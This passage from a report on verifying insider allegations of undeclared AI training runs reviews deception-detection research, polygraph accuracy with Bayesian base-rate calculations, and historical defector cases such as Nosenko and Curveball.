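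Sometimes two insiders report the same thing. Vernham, Vrij and colleagues (2020), in *Applying the Verifiability Approach to Deception Detection in Alibi Witness Situations*, tested pairs who all claimed to have carried out a mission together. In the lying pairs, one person had done it alone while the other committed a mock theft. Truthful pairs gave more checkable details showing that they had been together. Writing a joint statement increased the number of these details for truthful pairs but not for lying pairs. If Nair also came forward, the inspectors could ask for separate accounts and then a joint one. This would help if the two women had never been in the hall together, but it would do little against two planted sources who had been there together.

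### Other features of statements

The best-known older method is criteria-based content analysis, which the German psychologists Günter Köhnken and Max Steller turned into a list of 19 criteria in the late 1980s. Experts use it to judge children's testimony in sexual abuse cases, where the only evidence is often the conflicting accounts of the child and the defendant. They look for features such as a story told out of order, an unexpected complication, or an unprompted correction. The reasoning is that liars find some of these features hard to invent and avoid others for fear of sounding suspicious.

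This method comes from cases in which one person accuses another, so it fits the engineer's situation better than research on theft suspects' alibis does. But a child describes what somebody did to her, and the engineer may have little story to tell because she is reporting what she inferred from a screen. Scores also rise with age and with the quality of the interview. Experts therefore use a second checklist to allow for such influences, though Vrij and colleagues report that experts sometimes disagree about it.

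A related method, reality monitoring, scores how much detail an account contains about what the person saw, heard or felt, and about where and when things happened. It assumes that memories of real events contain more of this detail than memories of imagined events do. Coders can learn it in a few hours. *Cues to deception* reports accuracy of up to 70 percent for both methods.

Police and secret services are more likely to use a third method, scientific content analysis, which looks for things such as a change from "the car" to "the vehicle". Laboratory experiments have given no evidence that it works. Its supporters cite a field study with about 85 percent accuracy, but in most of the study's cases nobody knew who had lied. If an inspectorate recruits former investigators, some of them may trust the method.

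Vrij, Palena and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship between Complications, Common Knowledge Details and Self-handicapping Strategies and Veracity*, looked for features that an interviewer could notice without a transcript. A complication is anything that makes the story less simple, as when the engineer's badge fails and Nair has to let her in. A common-knowledge detail is something anyone could guess, such as that the hall was full of servers. Truth tellers gave more complications than liars did, fewer common-knowledge details, and fewer excuses for leaving things out, such as that it all happened months ago.

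Most volunteers in these studies described a trip they had supposedly taken. An honest engineer protecting Nair would also make excuses, and a sponsor can write a broken badge into the script. Vrij, Palena and colleagues add that nobody has yet shown interviewers can count these features as they listen.

An interviewer can also encourage people to say more by playing a model statement, a recording of somebody describing an unrelated event at great length. This shows them how much detail the interviewer wants, and truthful people should have more to add than liars. Vrij and colleagues report that model statements drew out complications as a sign of truthfulness among British, Russian and South Korean participants. Their effect on checkable details is less certain. A study of insurance claims that used a model statement found an effect size of 1.22, but Bogaard, Meijer and van der Plas found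 in 2020 that adding one did not improve the verifiability approach.

Model statements belong to a set of techniques that also includes unexpected questions and extra mental tasks during the interview. Across 23 studies, observers judged 60 percent of people correctly when interviewers used such a technique and 48 percent when they did not. This comparison overstates the gain, because people usually do better than 48 percent without any help. Observers who knew what to listen for judged 76 percent correctly, compared with 52 percent for those who did not.

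### Is richness of detail enough?

The simplest method is to count all the details, whether or not anyone could check them. In the Dutch replication, truth tellers gave 24.8 details and liars 17.6, an effect size of 0.80, compared with 0.50 for checkable details alone. Verschuere and colleagues found the same pattern in the data from the original Israeli experiment, with effect sizes of 1.56 for all details and 1.14 for checkable ones. In both experiments, counting only checkable details took more work and distinguished truth tellers from liars less well. Verschuere and colleagues argue that researchers should prefer the simpler count until someone shows that the harder one adds something.

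*How researchers can make verbal lie detection more attractive for practitioners* states that the total number of details seems to be the most diagnostic feature of a statement but is unsuitable in practice, partly because nobody can count details during an interview. This objection matters at a border crossing, but an inspectorate that receives a few serious reports a year could easily transcribe its interviews and count the details afterwards.

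Judging a statement by a general impression of how detailed it is works less well than counting the details. In *Arabic within culture forensic interviews*, observers watched one Arabic speaker who was either lying or telling the truth. Of those who watched the liar, 43 percent recognised the lie without any advice, but only 23 percent did after the researchers told them to pay attention to detail. The experiment had only one liar, so the result may reflect that person more than the advice. In *I Told You So!*, Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026) had 246 people list what they thought gave liars away and then judge true and false statements. Those with more accurate beliefs about verbal cues found true statements slightly more credible, but they were no better at doubting false ones.

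The table sets out the main results, with the same conversion to percentages as before.

| Feature scored | Evidence | Effect size | Correct, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable details | 20 comparisons (Palena and colleagues) | 0.42 | 58% |
| Checkable details | 28 comparisons (*Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach*) | 0.49 | 60% |
| Content criteria, adults | 39 studies (Vrij and colleagues) | 0.55 | 61% |
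| Content criteria, children | 22 studies (Vrij and colleagues) | 0.78 | 65% |
| Reality monitoring | 40 studies (Vrij and colleagues) | 0.55 | 61% |
| Complications | 18 samples (Vrij, Palena and colleagues) | 0.58 | 61% |
| Common-knowledge details | 12 samples (Vrij, Palena and colleagues) | 0.40 | 58% |
| All details | 17 samples (Vrij, Palena and colleagues) | 0.45 | 59% |

Apart from the result for children, the methods are about equally accurate, and all of them do worse than the 68 percent that Hartwig and Bond estimated for formulas combining several ordinary cues.

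### No cut-off, and few laboratories

These figures describe differences between groups. To judge one engineer, an inspector would need to know how many checkable details are enough, and Vrij, Palena and colleagues say this question has no answer. Some people talk more than others, and some events offer more to describe.

In the Dutch replication, the average truth teller gave 7.2 checkable details, about as many as the average liar in the original Israeli experiment. A cut-off halfway between the Israeli averages for truth tellers and liars, at about 12.5, would have classed more than half of the Dutch truth tellers as liars, even though the two teams used nearly the same procedure. A report about a data centre differs from both experiments much more than they differ from each other.

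Researchers have proposed using the share of details that are checkable, since this adjusts for how much a person talks. Both meta-analyses found an effect of 0.49 for this measure, but in the Dutch replication a similar ratio did not differ significantly between liars and truth tellers. Vrij, Palena and colleagues suggest weighing signs of truth against signs of lying. An inspector would then have more confidence in an account with several complications and few common-knowledge details. This sounds sensible, but it doesn't give the inspector a number to use.

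The other criticism is that little of the research is independent. A 2020 review found 13 reports on the verifiability approach, each involving at least one of the approach's three inventors. All the research on complications and common-knowledge details comes from Vrij's laboratory. Verschuere and colleagues describe their replication as the first fully independent study of the verifiability approach, although Verschuere himself has long worked with Nahari and Vrij. They also cite evidence that people who design a tool tend to report larger effects than outsiders do.

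More than 20 laboratories contributed to the meta-analyses of reality monitoring and of content criteria in adults, and more than 15 contributed to the meta-analysis on children. An effect of 0.55 from that many laboratories is a safer basis for a decision than an effect of 0.58 from a single laboratory.

### Counting details and checking them

In all these experiments, the coders judged only whether a detail could be checked, and nobody then checked it. A liar who invents a friend called Mike gets the same points as a truth teller who met a real one. The passage naming Priya Nair would likewise get seven points even if she did not exist.

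CREST's *A short guide to aid in deception detection* gives interviewers a technique for drawing out checkable details and using their number to help judge whether an account is true. Drawing out the details is more useful to an inspectorate than counting them, because once the engineer has named a date, a supplier or a colleague, the inspectors can find out whether she was right without needing a cut-off for the number of details.

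If a detail turns out to be false, the interviewer has something definite to ask her about. Vrij and colleagues point out that studying what people say can produce conclusive evidence, such as a fact that contradicts the account, while studying behaviour cannot. A false detail may still have an innocent explanation. For example, she may have changed Nair's name to protect Nair.

Inspectors can also learn about the site from a detail that turns out true, whoever sent the message. If the engineer says that the hall ran at full power day and night for six weeks, and the electricity company's figures match, this is some evidence of a large computing job even if she wrote out of spite. The number of checkable details bears only on whether she is sincere. Checking can also expose an honest mistake. If the power figures rise every morning and fall every night, the hall may have been serving customers,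 and an engineer who sincerely believed it was being used for a training run was probably wrong.

The inspectorate can't check everything that coders would call checkable. The door log belongs to the developer, and asking for the entries of 3 March would show the developer which day to look into. If the inspectors questioned Nair, she would know who had been with her. The police can seize a log or question a witness, but an inspectorate may not have these powers, and using them could expose the source. So the inspectors might adapt the information protocol and ask the engineer for details they could confirm without approaching her employer, such as the name of a delivery company or the date of a local power cut.

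Even careful checking can miss a lie inside a true story. According to Vrij and colleagues, liars more often build on largely true accounts than invent a story from nothing. For example, a rival company could recruit someone who works at the site. She did badge into Hall 2 with Nair on 3 March, and the screen did show one job using every chip. Her only lie is that the job was an undeclared training run, when the developer had declared it. All seven checkable details would pass, as they would if an honest engineer had misread the screen and sent the same passage.

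Vrij and colleagues describe two experiments suggesting that such a source might still say less than an honest one. In one, everybody carried out the same mission, and the liars had to lie only about its purpose. The interviewer never asked about the purpose, so the liars could answer every question truthfully, but they still gave fewer details than the truth tellers. In the other, the liars left out one part of a mission and told the truth about the rest. They described even the true parts in less detail, apparently because they wanted to keep the story simple. An inspectorate can't rely on this, since a sponsor can coach a planted source to be forthcoming and an honest engineer may also hold something back.

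The inspectors should therefore ask whether each detail would be the same if there were no undeclared run. The door log and Nair's presence would be the same either way, so confirming them shows only that the engineer was in the hall. But a hall that was serving customers would not produce saved copies of a half-trained model that matches nothing the developer has declared. If the engineer can say where those copies are, that detail is worth more than the other seven.

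## What a test result adds to the odds that a report is false

Sensitivity and the false positive rate describe how a test performs on people already known to be lying or telling the truth. An inspector with the engineer's result has to reason in the other direction, from the result to the chance that she is lying.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

In the National Research Council's example of ten spies among 10,000 employees, the test has an accuracy index of 0.90. At one threshold, it catches 80 percent of the spies. At a higher threshold, where only people with very strong reactions fail, it catches 20 percent.

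| Result | Spies | Loyal employees | Chance that someone with this result is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First threshold, fail | 8 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| First threshold, pass | 2 | 8,392 | 0.02% |
| Stricter threshold, fail | 2 | 39 | 5% |
| Stricter threshold, pass | 8 | 9,951 | 0.08% |

With the first threshold, an employee who fails is still 200 times more likely to be loyal than to be a spy. With the stricter threshold, most loyal employees pass, but 95 percent of all employees who fail are still loyal.

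Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answers without a table. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds of lying after the result = odds of lying before it × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio of a fail = sensitivity / false positive rate

likelihood ratio of a pass = (1 − sensitivity) / (1 − false positive rate)

Before the test, the odds that an employee is a spy are 10 to 9,990, or 1 to 999. With the first threshold, 80 percent of spies and 16 percent of loyal employees fail, so a fail has a likelihood ratio of 5 and raises the odds to 5 to 999, or about 1 to 200. A pass has a ratio of about 0.24, so it lowers the odds. A result with a ratio of 1 would leave them unchanged.

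The chance that someone who fails is guilty therefore depends on how many of the people tested are guilty. In another of the National Research Council's examples, a test with an index of 0.80 catches half of the liars. Someone who fails it has an 81 percent chance of being guilty if half of the people tested are guilty, but only a 0.4 percent chance if 1 in 1,000 is.

### One engineer's allegation

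Spies are rare among laboratory staff because nearly everyone there came to do the work. People who accuse an AI developer of hiding a training run are a much more mixed group, so planted and invented reports may be far more common among them than spies are among staff.

This example assumes that 30 percent of reports are lies, so 1,000 reports include 300 lies and 700 honest reports. If every source takes the test with the first threshold, 240 of the liars and 112 of the honest sources fail. A source who fails therefore has about a 68 percent chance of being a liar (240 out of 352). Of the 648 who pass, 60 are lying, or about 9 percent.

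These results are far more useful than those for spies, although the test is the same. Still, nearly one in three people who fail is honest. The National Research Council notes that doctors who screen with an imperfect test can usually follow it with a more accurate one, but no such follow-up test exists for the polygraph. An inspectorate is better placed than a personnel office because it can often check the claims in the report.

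With the stricter threshold, a fail would raise the chance that a report is false from 30 percent to about 96 percent, but only 60 of the 300 liars would fail, and a pass would lower the chance only to 26 percent. The 96 percent figure assumes that just 0.4 percent of honest people react strongly enough to fail, which depends on the exact shape of the far end of a bell curve. If 2 percent did, a fail would raise the chance only to 81 percent.

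An inconclusive test also has a likelihood ratio. Raymond Nelson, a director of the American Polygraph Association, and Finley Turner applied Bayes' rule to the association's accuracy survey in its *Polygraph & Forensic Credibility Assessment* (2017). In the survey, 81.2 percent of liars failed and 8.3 percent passed, while 14.4 percent of truthful people failed and 71.7 percent passed. The other 10.5 percent of liars and 13.9 percent of truthful people got no verdict. An inconclusive test is therefore slight evidence of honesty, and would lower a 30 percent chance that a report is false to about 24 percent. An FBI supervisor said his bureau treated inconclusive tests as a sign of deception, which moves the estimate in the wrong direction.

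### From an effect size to a probability

To turn an interview study's effect size, d, into odds, the inspector first converts it to an accuracy index, with the same formula as before:

A = Φ(d/√2)

The √2 is there because the index compares a random liar with a random truth teller, and the variances of their scores add. *Transforming the area under the normal curve (AUC) into Cohen's d* (Salgado, 2018) gives the same relation in reverse, d = √2 × z(A), where z is the inverse of Φ. Ruscio and Gera (2013) point out that researchers can also calculate the index directly from the scores without assuming bell curves, a method that suits counts of contradictions better.

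To find the sensitivity, the inspector also has to fix the false positive rate. If 16 percent of honest people fail, the threshold lies 0.99 standard deviations above their average, and

sensitivity = Φ(d − 0.99)

For checkable details, one of the two pooled estimates was d = 0.49, which gives an index of about 0.64 and a sensitivity of Φ(−0.50), or 31 percent. A fail, meaning suspiciously few checkable details, has a likelihood ratio of 1.9. It raises the probability that a report is false from 30 percent to only about 45 percent, while a pass lowers it to about 26 percent. Even these figures are generous, since the method has no agreed cut-off.

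*Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews* (Hartwig, Granhag and Strömwall, 2006) reports the experiment in which Swedish trainees held back evidence and judged 85.4 percent of suspects correctly. If the errors fall equally on liars and truth tellers, d is twice the z of 0.854, or 2.11, and the index is about 0.93. The table compares this with other results, assuming throughout a 30 percent chance of a lie before the test and that 16 percent of honest people fail. The row for American officers also assumes equal error rates.

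| Method | Accuracy index | Liars who fail | Chance of a lie after a fail | After a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided judgment | 0.57 | 23% | 38% | 28% |
| Checkable details | 0.64 | 31% | 45% | 26% |
| Withheld evidence, American officers | 0.71 | 41% | 52% | 23% |
| Polygraph, laboratory median | 0.86 | 70% | 65% | 13% |
| Polygraph, spy-screening example | 0.90 | 80% | 68% | 9% |
| Withheld evidence, Swedish trainees | 0.93 | 87% | 70% | 6% |

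The column for fails flattens out towards the bottom. If 16 percent of honest people fail, even a method that catches every liar has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.16, or 6.25, so a fail can raise a 30 percent probability that the report is false to no more than 73 percent. Catching more liars mostly makes a pass more reassuring. To make a fail stronger evidence, the inspectorate would have to reduce the share of honest people who fail.

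The Swedish row is the least reliable. The published percentages correspond to correct judgments of 18 of 21 liars and 17 of 20 truth tellers, so the false positive rate is based on three misjudged truth tellers. At the trainees' actual error rates, a fail would mean a 71 percent chance of a lie. That chance would be 60 percent if they had misjudged two more truth tellers, and 88 percent if they had misjudged two fewer.

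A test result is useful to the inspectorate only if it could change a decision. Suppose inspectors visit a site unless they think the report is more likely than not a lie. They would go if the chance of a lie were 30 percent, and they would still go at 45 or 26 percent, so scoring the engineer's checkable details would not change their decision. A failed polygraph test would stop them from going, and in 112 of the 1,000 cases they would be ignoring an honest source.

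### If 30 percent is the wrong figure

The 30 percent is a guess, and changing it changes the answer a great deal. The next table uses the polygraph from the spy-screening example and the score for checkable details.

| Lies among reports | Polygraph, fail | Polygraph, pass | Checkable details, fail | Checkable details, pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 1% | 9% | 4% |
| 10% | 36% | 3% | 18% | 8% |
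| 30% | 68% | 9% | 45% | 26% |
| 50% | 83% | 19% | 66% | 45% |
| 70% | 92% | 36% | 82% | 66% |

If one report in ten is a lie, most people who fail the polygraph test are honest. If seven in ten are lies, someone who passes is more likely to be lying than a random source in the first case.

The National Research Council found that the base rate, or the share of people tested who are lying, matters far more than the quality of the test. In its tables, when a test with an accuracy index of 0.90 catches 80 percent of liars and one person in ten is lying, 1.9 truthful people fail for every liar who does. With a much worse test, with an index of 0.60, the number is 6.7. With the better test but only one liar in a hundred people, it is 21.

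The inspectorate would therefore have to choose its starting figure carefully. Nelson and Turner discuss starting at 50 percent when nothing is known. From there, a failed test would make the engineer 83 percent likely to be a liar, when a lower starting figure might have left her more likely honest than not. They prefer figures drawn from records or the facts of the case, and warn against using an investigator's hunch. If an inspector is already 99.9 percent sure that a report is a plant, a pass on the polygraph lowers that only to 99.6 percent, too little to change the inspector's mind.

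Records would help only if the inspectorate also checked reports it disbelieved. Until then, it could calculate the chance that a report is false after a failed test, using several estimates of that chance before the test. If a failed test would change the decision with a starting estimate of 50 percent but not 10 percent, the inspectors know that their decision depends on their guess at the starting estimate.

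### A source with a coach

The accuracy figures come almost entirely from untrained people, and the National Research Council thought the polygraph figures were too high even for them. So for a trained source, the figures above are upper bounds on how much an inspector can learn from a result.

Suppose half of the 300 lies come from sources coached by a sponsor, and only 20 percent of these sources fail the test. The other half come from people acting alone, who still fail 80 percent of the time. These proportions are invented.

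| Source | Reports | Fail | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coached by a sponsor | 150 | 30 | 120 |
| Lying without help | 150 | 120 | 30 |
| Honest | 700 | 112 | 588 |

Before the test, 15 percent of the reports were coached plants. The share is 16 percent among people who pass and 11 percent among those who fail. The test screens out most of the people with a grudge, but a pass gives the inspectors no useful information about whether a sponsor is involved, which is the possibility they have most reason to fear. On these figures, a fail points to an amateur or an honest person. The real effect of coaching could be smaller, but inspectors would need some reason to believe that before treating a pass as evidence against a plant.

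### Two results for the same person

If one fail multiplies the odds of a lie by 5 and another by 1.9, multiplying by both can overstate the odds, because the two tests may be wrong about the same people. With a 30 percent chance of a lie beforehand, multiplying by both gives an 80 percent chance that an engineer who failed the polygraph test and gave few checkable details is lying. Nelson and Turner multiply this way for two polygraph tests, and a 50 percent chance of lying rises to 85 percent after one fail and 97 percent after two.

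The multiplication is correct only if honest people who fail one test are no more likely than other honest people to fail the other, and the same is true of liars. The National Research Council warns that any dependence between tests shrinks the gain. Nelson and Turner acknowledge that nobody has fully investigated whether repeated polygraph tests are independent, and that two tests of the same kind may share a weakness.

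Two quite different methods could also err for the same reason. If the engineer is honest but terrified of exposure, she may react strongly to an accusing question and also leave out the date and her colleague's name. Suppose 25 percent of honest people who fail the polygraph also fail on details, instead of the usual 16. Failing both then raises the probability that her report is false from 30 percent to about 72, barely more than the 68 from failing the polygraph alone. The preparation that gets a coached source through one test may well get her through the other.

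The error rates also depend on how the inspectorate combines the two results. If it distrusted anyone who failed either test, it would wrongly distrust 29 percent of honest sources, even if the tests were independent. If it distrusted only people who failed both, it would wrongly distrust fewer than 3 percent of honest sources but miss three quarters of the liars.

### One confirmed fact

All these percentages concern lying, but the inspectorate wants to know whether there is a hidden run. Suppose that 200 of the 700 honest engineers have misread what they saw. With the 300 lies, half of the 1,000 reports are false. Engineers who are sincerely mistaken pass the polygraph test as often as those who are right, so the 648 sources who pass include 60 liars and 168 people who are wrong in good faith. About 35 percent of the reports that pass are false, although only 9 percent are lies.

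Checking a fact about the site works differently, because the likelihood ratio compares how likely that fact is if the run happened with how likely it is if it didn't. Suppose the engineer writes that one hall drew full power day and night for six weeks, and the electricity company's records agree. No study has measured such a ratio for insider reports, so these figures are again invented. If the records would agree in 80 percent of cases where the report is true and 10 percent where it is false, because other heavy computing can look the same, the inspectors would confirm 400 true reports and 50 false ones out of the 1,000. A confirmed report would then have an 11 percent chance of being false, which is lower than after a pass on a polygraph test, even with optimistic assumptions about the test's accuracy.

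This check would do less against a sponsor who chose the fact because the records would support it. If all 150 coached sources had such a fact in their scripts, the inspectors would confirm 185 false reports alongside the 400 true ones, so 32 percent of confirmed reports would be false.

The sponsor has much less room to deceive inspectors if the fact they check could hardly exist without the run, as with saved copies of an undeclared model. If inspectors found such copies for half of 500 true reports and 1 percent of 500 false ones, they would confirm 250 true reports and 5 false ones, and a confirmed report would have about a 2 percent chance of being false.

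## Polygraphs and interviews in real defector and informant cases

The calculations for coached sources used invented figures because no agency publishes how often the sources it tested turned out to be lying. Inquiries, declassified files and boasts by the other side have made a few individual cases public. The people in these cases are more like the engineer than theft suspects are, because they made claims about an organisation they knew from inside.

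### Yuri Nosenko's three polygraph tests

Yuri Nosenko, an officer in the KGB, the Soviet security service, contacted an American diplomat in Geneva in June 1962 and defected in February 1964. He said he had reviewed the KGB's file on Lee Harvey Oswald, President Kennedy's assassin, who had once defected to the Soviet Union. He also said the KGB had taken no interest in Oswald and had not recruited him, which is what the KGB would have wanted Nosenko to say if it had sent him.

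The CIA gave Yuri Nosenko polygraph tests in 1964, 1966 and 1968. A decade later, a committee of the US House of Representatives reinvestigated the Kennedy assassination and hired Richard Arther, who ran a private lie detection firm in New York, to examine the charts. Arther (1979), in *The Analysis of Yuri Nosenko's Polygraph Examination*, and the CIA's reviewers disagreed about which test to believe.

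| Test | Questions | Examiner's verdict | CIA's view in the 1970s | Arther's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 1964 | More than 50 about the case in four and a half hours, one of them on Oswald | Lying, but not about Oswald | Invalid or inconclusive | Disregard |
| October 1966, same examiner | 32 naming Oswald, others over the following days | Lying about Oswald and about why he defected | Invalid or inconclusive | The most reliable of the three on Oswald |
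| August 1968, new examiner | About 60, two of them on Oswald | Substantially truthful | Valid | Disregard |

Arther first read the charts without knowing which questions concerned the case. In the 1964 recordings, the CIA's examiner had seen no reaction to the question about Oswald. Arther thought the same question drew the strongest sign of lying, stronger than any of the six reactions the examiner had counted in that series.

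Arther objected mostly to the questions in the 1968 test. The examiner asked "Did you actually review the KGB file on Oswald?" without giving a date, so Nosenko could have truthfully said yes even if he first saw the file after the assassination. The other question about Oswald combined training and assignments, and Nosenko might have been truthful about one and lying about the other. Both questions came late in a long session, when Arther believed a tired liar would stop reacting.

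Arther also distrusted the test because the examiner had passed Nosenko when he denied that the KGB might ever send an officer as a false defector. Every intelligence officer the committee interviewed had said that the KGB was capable of it. But Nosenko was giving an opinion, and he could sincerely have held a mistaken one.

Arther's own method has a weakness, because he picked out the two or three questions in each series of the 1966 test that drew the strongest reactions, and any set of charts will have some of those. He listed ten questions about Oswald that he thought showed lying, but he didn't report whether Nosenko reacted more strongly to them than to the comparison questions. The CIA's reviewers were not neutral either, since the Office of Security, which confirmed the 1968 test result in 1976, had supervised that test.

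### Using the polygraph to press for a confession

The harshest account of the first two tests is in *The Monster Plot* (1976), an internal CIA review led by the officer John Hart. The officers handling Nosenko told the examiner in advance to find signs of deception whether or not the charts contained any. They wanted the 1964 test to create a hostile atmosphere, and planned for Nosenko to be told he had failed whatever the result. The CIA then held him prisoner for most of his first five years in the United States, for long periods with nothing to read and nobody to talk to.

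By 1966 Nosenko's interrogators had given up hope that boredom would break him. They decided to use the polygraph again "for whatever added pressure it offered", and hoped to learn details "which we could use in fabricating an ostensible Nosenko confession". These aims make the result useless as evidence of lying. Arther rated this test the most reliable because its questions were specific and came early, but well-worded questions can't make up for what the CIA had done to Nosenko.

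Captivity also distorted what Nosenko could say in an interview. In June 1964 John Gittinger, a CIA psychologist, gave him a test that suggested a well below average memory. When interrogators confronted him with contradictions in his story, he often answered that he didn't know or didn't remember. After his release, his debriefers found that his memory was exceptionally good, and Hart's team blamed the earlier test score on anxiety. Interviewers who look for contradictions assume that the person can remember what happened, so fear that impairs memory can make an honest person look like a liar in an interview, just as fear can on a polygraph.

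By contrast, the CIA accepted another KGB defector, Anatoliy Golitsyn, as genuine within about three months of his arrival in December 1961. His polygraph test was inconclusive, but his handlers told him he had passed. In both cases, officers had made up their minds before the test and then reported whatever result suited them.

### What the CIA could check about Nosenko

Suspicion of Nosenko came largely from Golitsyn, who claimed that the KGB was running a huge deception campaign and would send someone to discredit him. After reading Golitsyn's debriefings, Nosenko's handler, Tennent Bagley, wrote in June 1962 that Nosenko might be part of such an operation. Critics later called Bagley's way of reading evidence "mirror reading". If Nosenko said that the KGB had failed to recruit anyone at the American embassy in Moscow in a certain period, Bagley and his colleagues concluded that it had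 succeeded. If another source confirmed something Nosenko had said, they suspected that source too.

Under Bayes' rule, if a confirmed lead makes it more likely that the source is a plant, a lead that proves false must make it less likely. An analyst who counts both against the source is therefore not judging by the evidence.

The starting estimate was also doubtful. Hart's team knew of no case in which the KGB had sent one of its officers to discredit an earlier defector. The intelligence officers whom the House committee interviewed established that the KGB could have done so, but not how often it did.

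Nosenko's leads were a better guide, because other people could follow them up. In 1962 he said that the KGB had recruited a code machine mechanic at the embassy in the early 1950s. The CIA's notes called the man a garage mechanic, which held up the FBI until Nosenko corrected the mistake in January 1964. By December 1965, before the interrogation and polygraph test of October 1966, the FBI had a limited confession from a former embassy mechanic that confirmed the main points. Searchers also found every microphone in the embassy that Nosenko had identified, and some he hadn't mentioned.

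A source whose leads are confirmed may still be a plant. Michal Goleniewski, a Polish intelligence officer who defected in 1961, had warned the CIA that the KGB would give away true information, and even sacrifice its own agents, to make a false source credible. CIA officers believed the KGB had done this for Heinz Felfe, a Soviet agent who spent ten years in West German intelligence, although Hart's team noted a debate about how valuable the sacrificed agents were. An investigator therefore has to ask how much a sponsor would lose by giving away each true lead. The KGB would have lost little by exposing a mechanic who had left Moscow in 1954, but microphones still in the embassy walls were probably worth more.

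Officers also spoiled the chance to compare the two defectors' accounts. In 1962 both said the KGB had discovered Petr Popov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who spied for the CIA until 1959, by following a CIA officer in Moscow, although they named different officers. The CIA later gave Golitsyn the transcripts of its meetings with Popov, and in June 1964 he told a new story, in which a KGB officer had already suspected Popov in Vienna. Hart's team suspected he had built it from the transcripts. Bagley's side accepted the new version because it contradicted Nosenko. If two engineers report the same site, inspectors should not show either of them what the other has said.

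The CIA eventually accepted Nosenko as a genuine defector. The House Select Committee on Assassinations' *Oswald in the Soviet Union* describes how he went from solitary confinement to working as a CIA consultant. But nobody outside Moscow could check what he had said about Oswald, and the committee said it was certain he had lied about it to somebody, as MuckRock's *CIA abandoned logic to clear Soviet defector Yuri Nosenko* recounts. Both judgments can be true, because a genuine defector may exaggerate how much he knew. Bagley never accepted Nosenko as genuine, and he also rejected Hart's account. In *Prepared Testimony of Mr. Tennent H. Bagley* (1978), he told the committee that Hart's evidence had misled it.

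### Cuba's double agents

The CIA trusted its sources in Cuba too much. In 1987 Florentino Aspillaga, a Cuban intelligence officer, defected and revealed that about four dozen of the CIA's recruits had secretly been loyal to Cuba, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *CIA Fooled by Massive Cold War Double-Agent Failure*. The agents reportedly passed CIA polygraph tests. Nobody can calculate how often the test failed without knowing how many of them took one and what the examiners asked, but so many double agents could hardly have lasted if testing had reliably caught them.

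Comparing the agents' reports would not have exposed them either, because Cuban intelligence could decide what each agent said and keep the reports consistent. The deception ended only when someone from the Cuban side exposed it.

Aspillaga was himself an insider whose claims needed checking, and the Cuban government backed up much of what he said. The Los Angeles Times article *Duped CIA, 'Double Agents' Claim* reported that within weeks Cuban television was showing double agents who claimed to have deceived the CIA for as long as 20 years. US officials answered that Cuba wanted to endanger American diplomats and distract attention from the defection. Cuba may well have exaggerated, but it had little reason to invent the basic story after Aspillaga had told it.

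Such mistakes can also be fatal to the people who meet a source. In 2009 a Jordanian posing as a CIA informant killed seven of the agency's officers and contractors in a suicide bombing at a camp in Afghanistan.

### An Iraqi defector who passed

Before the 2003 Iraq war, some defectors reached American agencies through the Iraqi National Congress, an umbrella group of exiles led by Ahmad Chalabi and opposed to Saddam Hussein. The State Department paid for a programme in which the group collected information and supplied defectors. By July 2002 the department had decided it couldn't justify the cost. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the United States Government's Relationship with the Iraqi National Congress*, a White House official did not want to lose one of the few sources on a country the United States might invade, and the Pentagon took over the programme.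 The CIA had already told senior Pentagon officials that it was worried about the group.

One of the group's defectors was an Iraqi major, called Source Two in a 2006 Senate report. According to the summary of that report in *The Intelligence Value of the Iraqi National Congress* (Orton 2019), American officers had doubts about him but stayed in contact because he had passed a polygraph test. Intelligence officials later labelled him a fabricator, but he was still one of the four human sources behind Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations in February 2003. A CIA analyst who had worked on the speech told the Senate investigators that "we lost the thread of concern" (quoted in Parry 2015, *America's Chalabi Legacy*).

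The polygraph missed a lie in this case only if the examiner asked about the claims that turned out to be false. A man can truthfully confirm his rank and his old job while inventing what he saw there. The officers more clearly erred by letting a pass, which at best lowers the odds of a lie, override specific reasons for doubt. The warning that followed also didn't stay attached to his reports. An inspectorate could prevent this second failure by recording its doubts in the same file as the claim, so that anyone quoting the claim would see them.

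Source Two was almost certainly the man called Harith in the Lawrence Journal-World's *Outsiders, defector helped make case for war*. Representatives of the Iraqi National Congress in Washington brought him to the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, in February 2002. Analysts thought his claim was crucial because it seemed to confirm the account of a more famous defector, known as Curveball.

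### Curveball, whom the analysts never met

Curveball, an Iraqi chemical engineer who reached Germany in the late 1990s, became the main source for the claim that Iraq had built mobile factories for biological weapons. German intelligence kept control of him and sent his information to the Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. The CIA never had access to him, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*, which describes the findings of the WMD Commission, a US inquiry that interviewed hundreds of intelligence officials. The Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that only one American intelligence official was known to have met him before the war, a Pentagon biological weapons specialist on loan to the CIA, who met him in May 2000.

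So the people who relied on Curveball had no chance to test him, and they received his account second-hand, so it may have changed on the way. American reports presented him as a project engineer who had helped supervise the design and production of the germ factories. In *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'* (Drogin and Goetz, 2005), five senior German officials said that he had never claimed to produce germ weapons or to have seen anyone else do so, and that they had warned the Americans that his information was unproven. The officials had an obvious interest in saying this after the war. Still, an engineer's report could also change on its way to an inspectorate through a friendly government, so the inspectorate should ask for the recording or a full transcript in the engineer's own language, including the questions.

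Curveball's case also shows that agreement between sources can be weak evidence. The Senate investigators concluded that he had no working connection with the Iraqi National Congress, so he and Harith did not share a sponsor, yet both accounts were false. Perhaps both men could guess what Western agencies hoped to hear. The 100 reports all came from Curveball, so their number did not make him more reliable.

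After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, which led the search for banned weapons, found that Iraq had no biological weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *Senate Intel Panel Releases Two Iraq Reports*. Nobody could check so directly while Curveball was talking to the Germans, because UN inspectors had left Iraq in 1998 and did not return until November 2002. Their absence was one reason agencies were so eager for defectors. An AI inspectorate with the right to visit a declared or suspected site would depend much less on judging the person who reported it.

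### How agencies handle informants and test results

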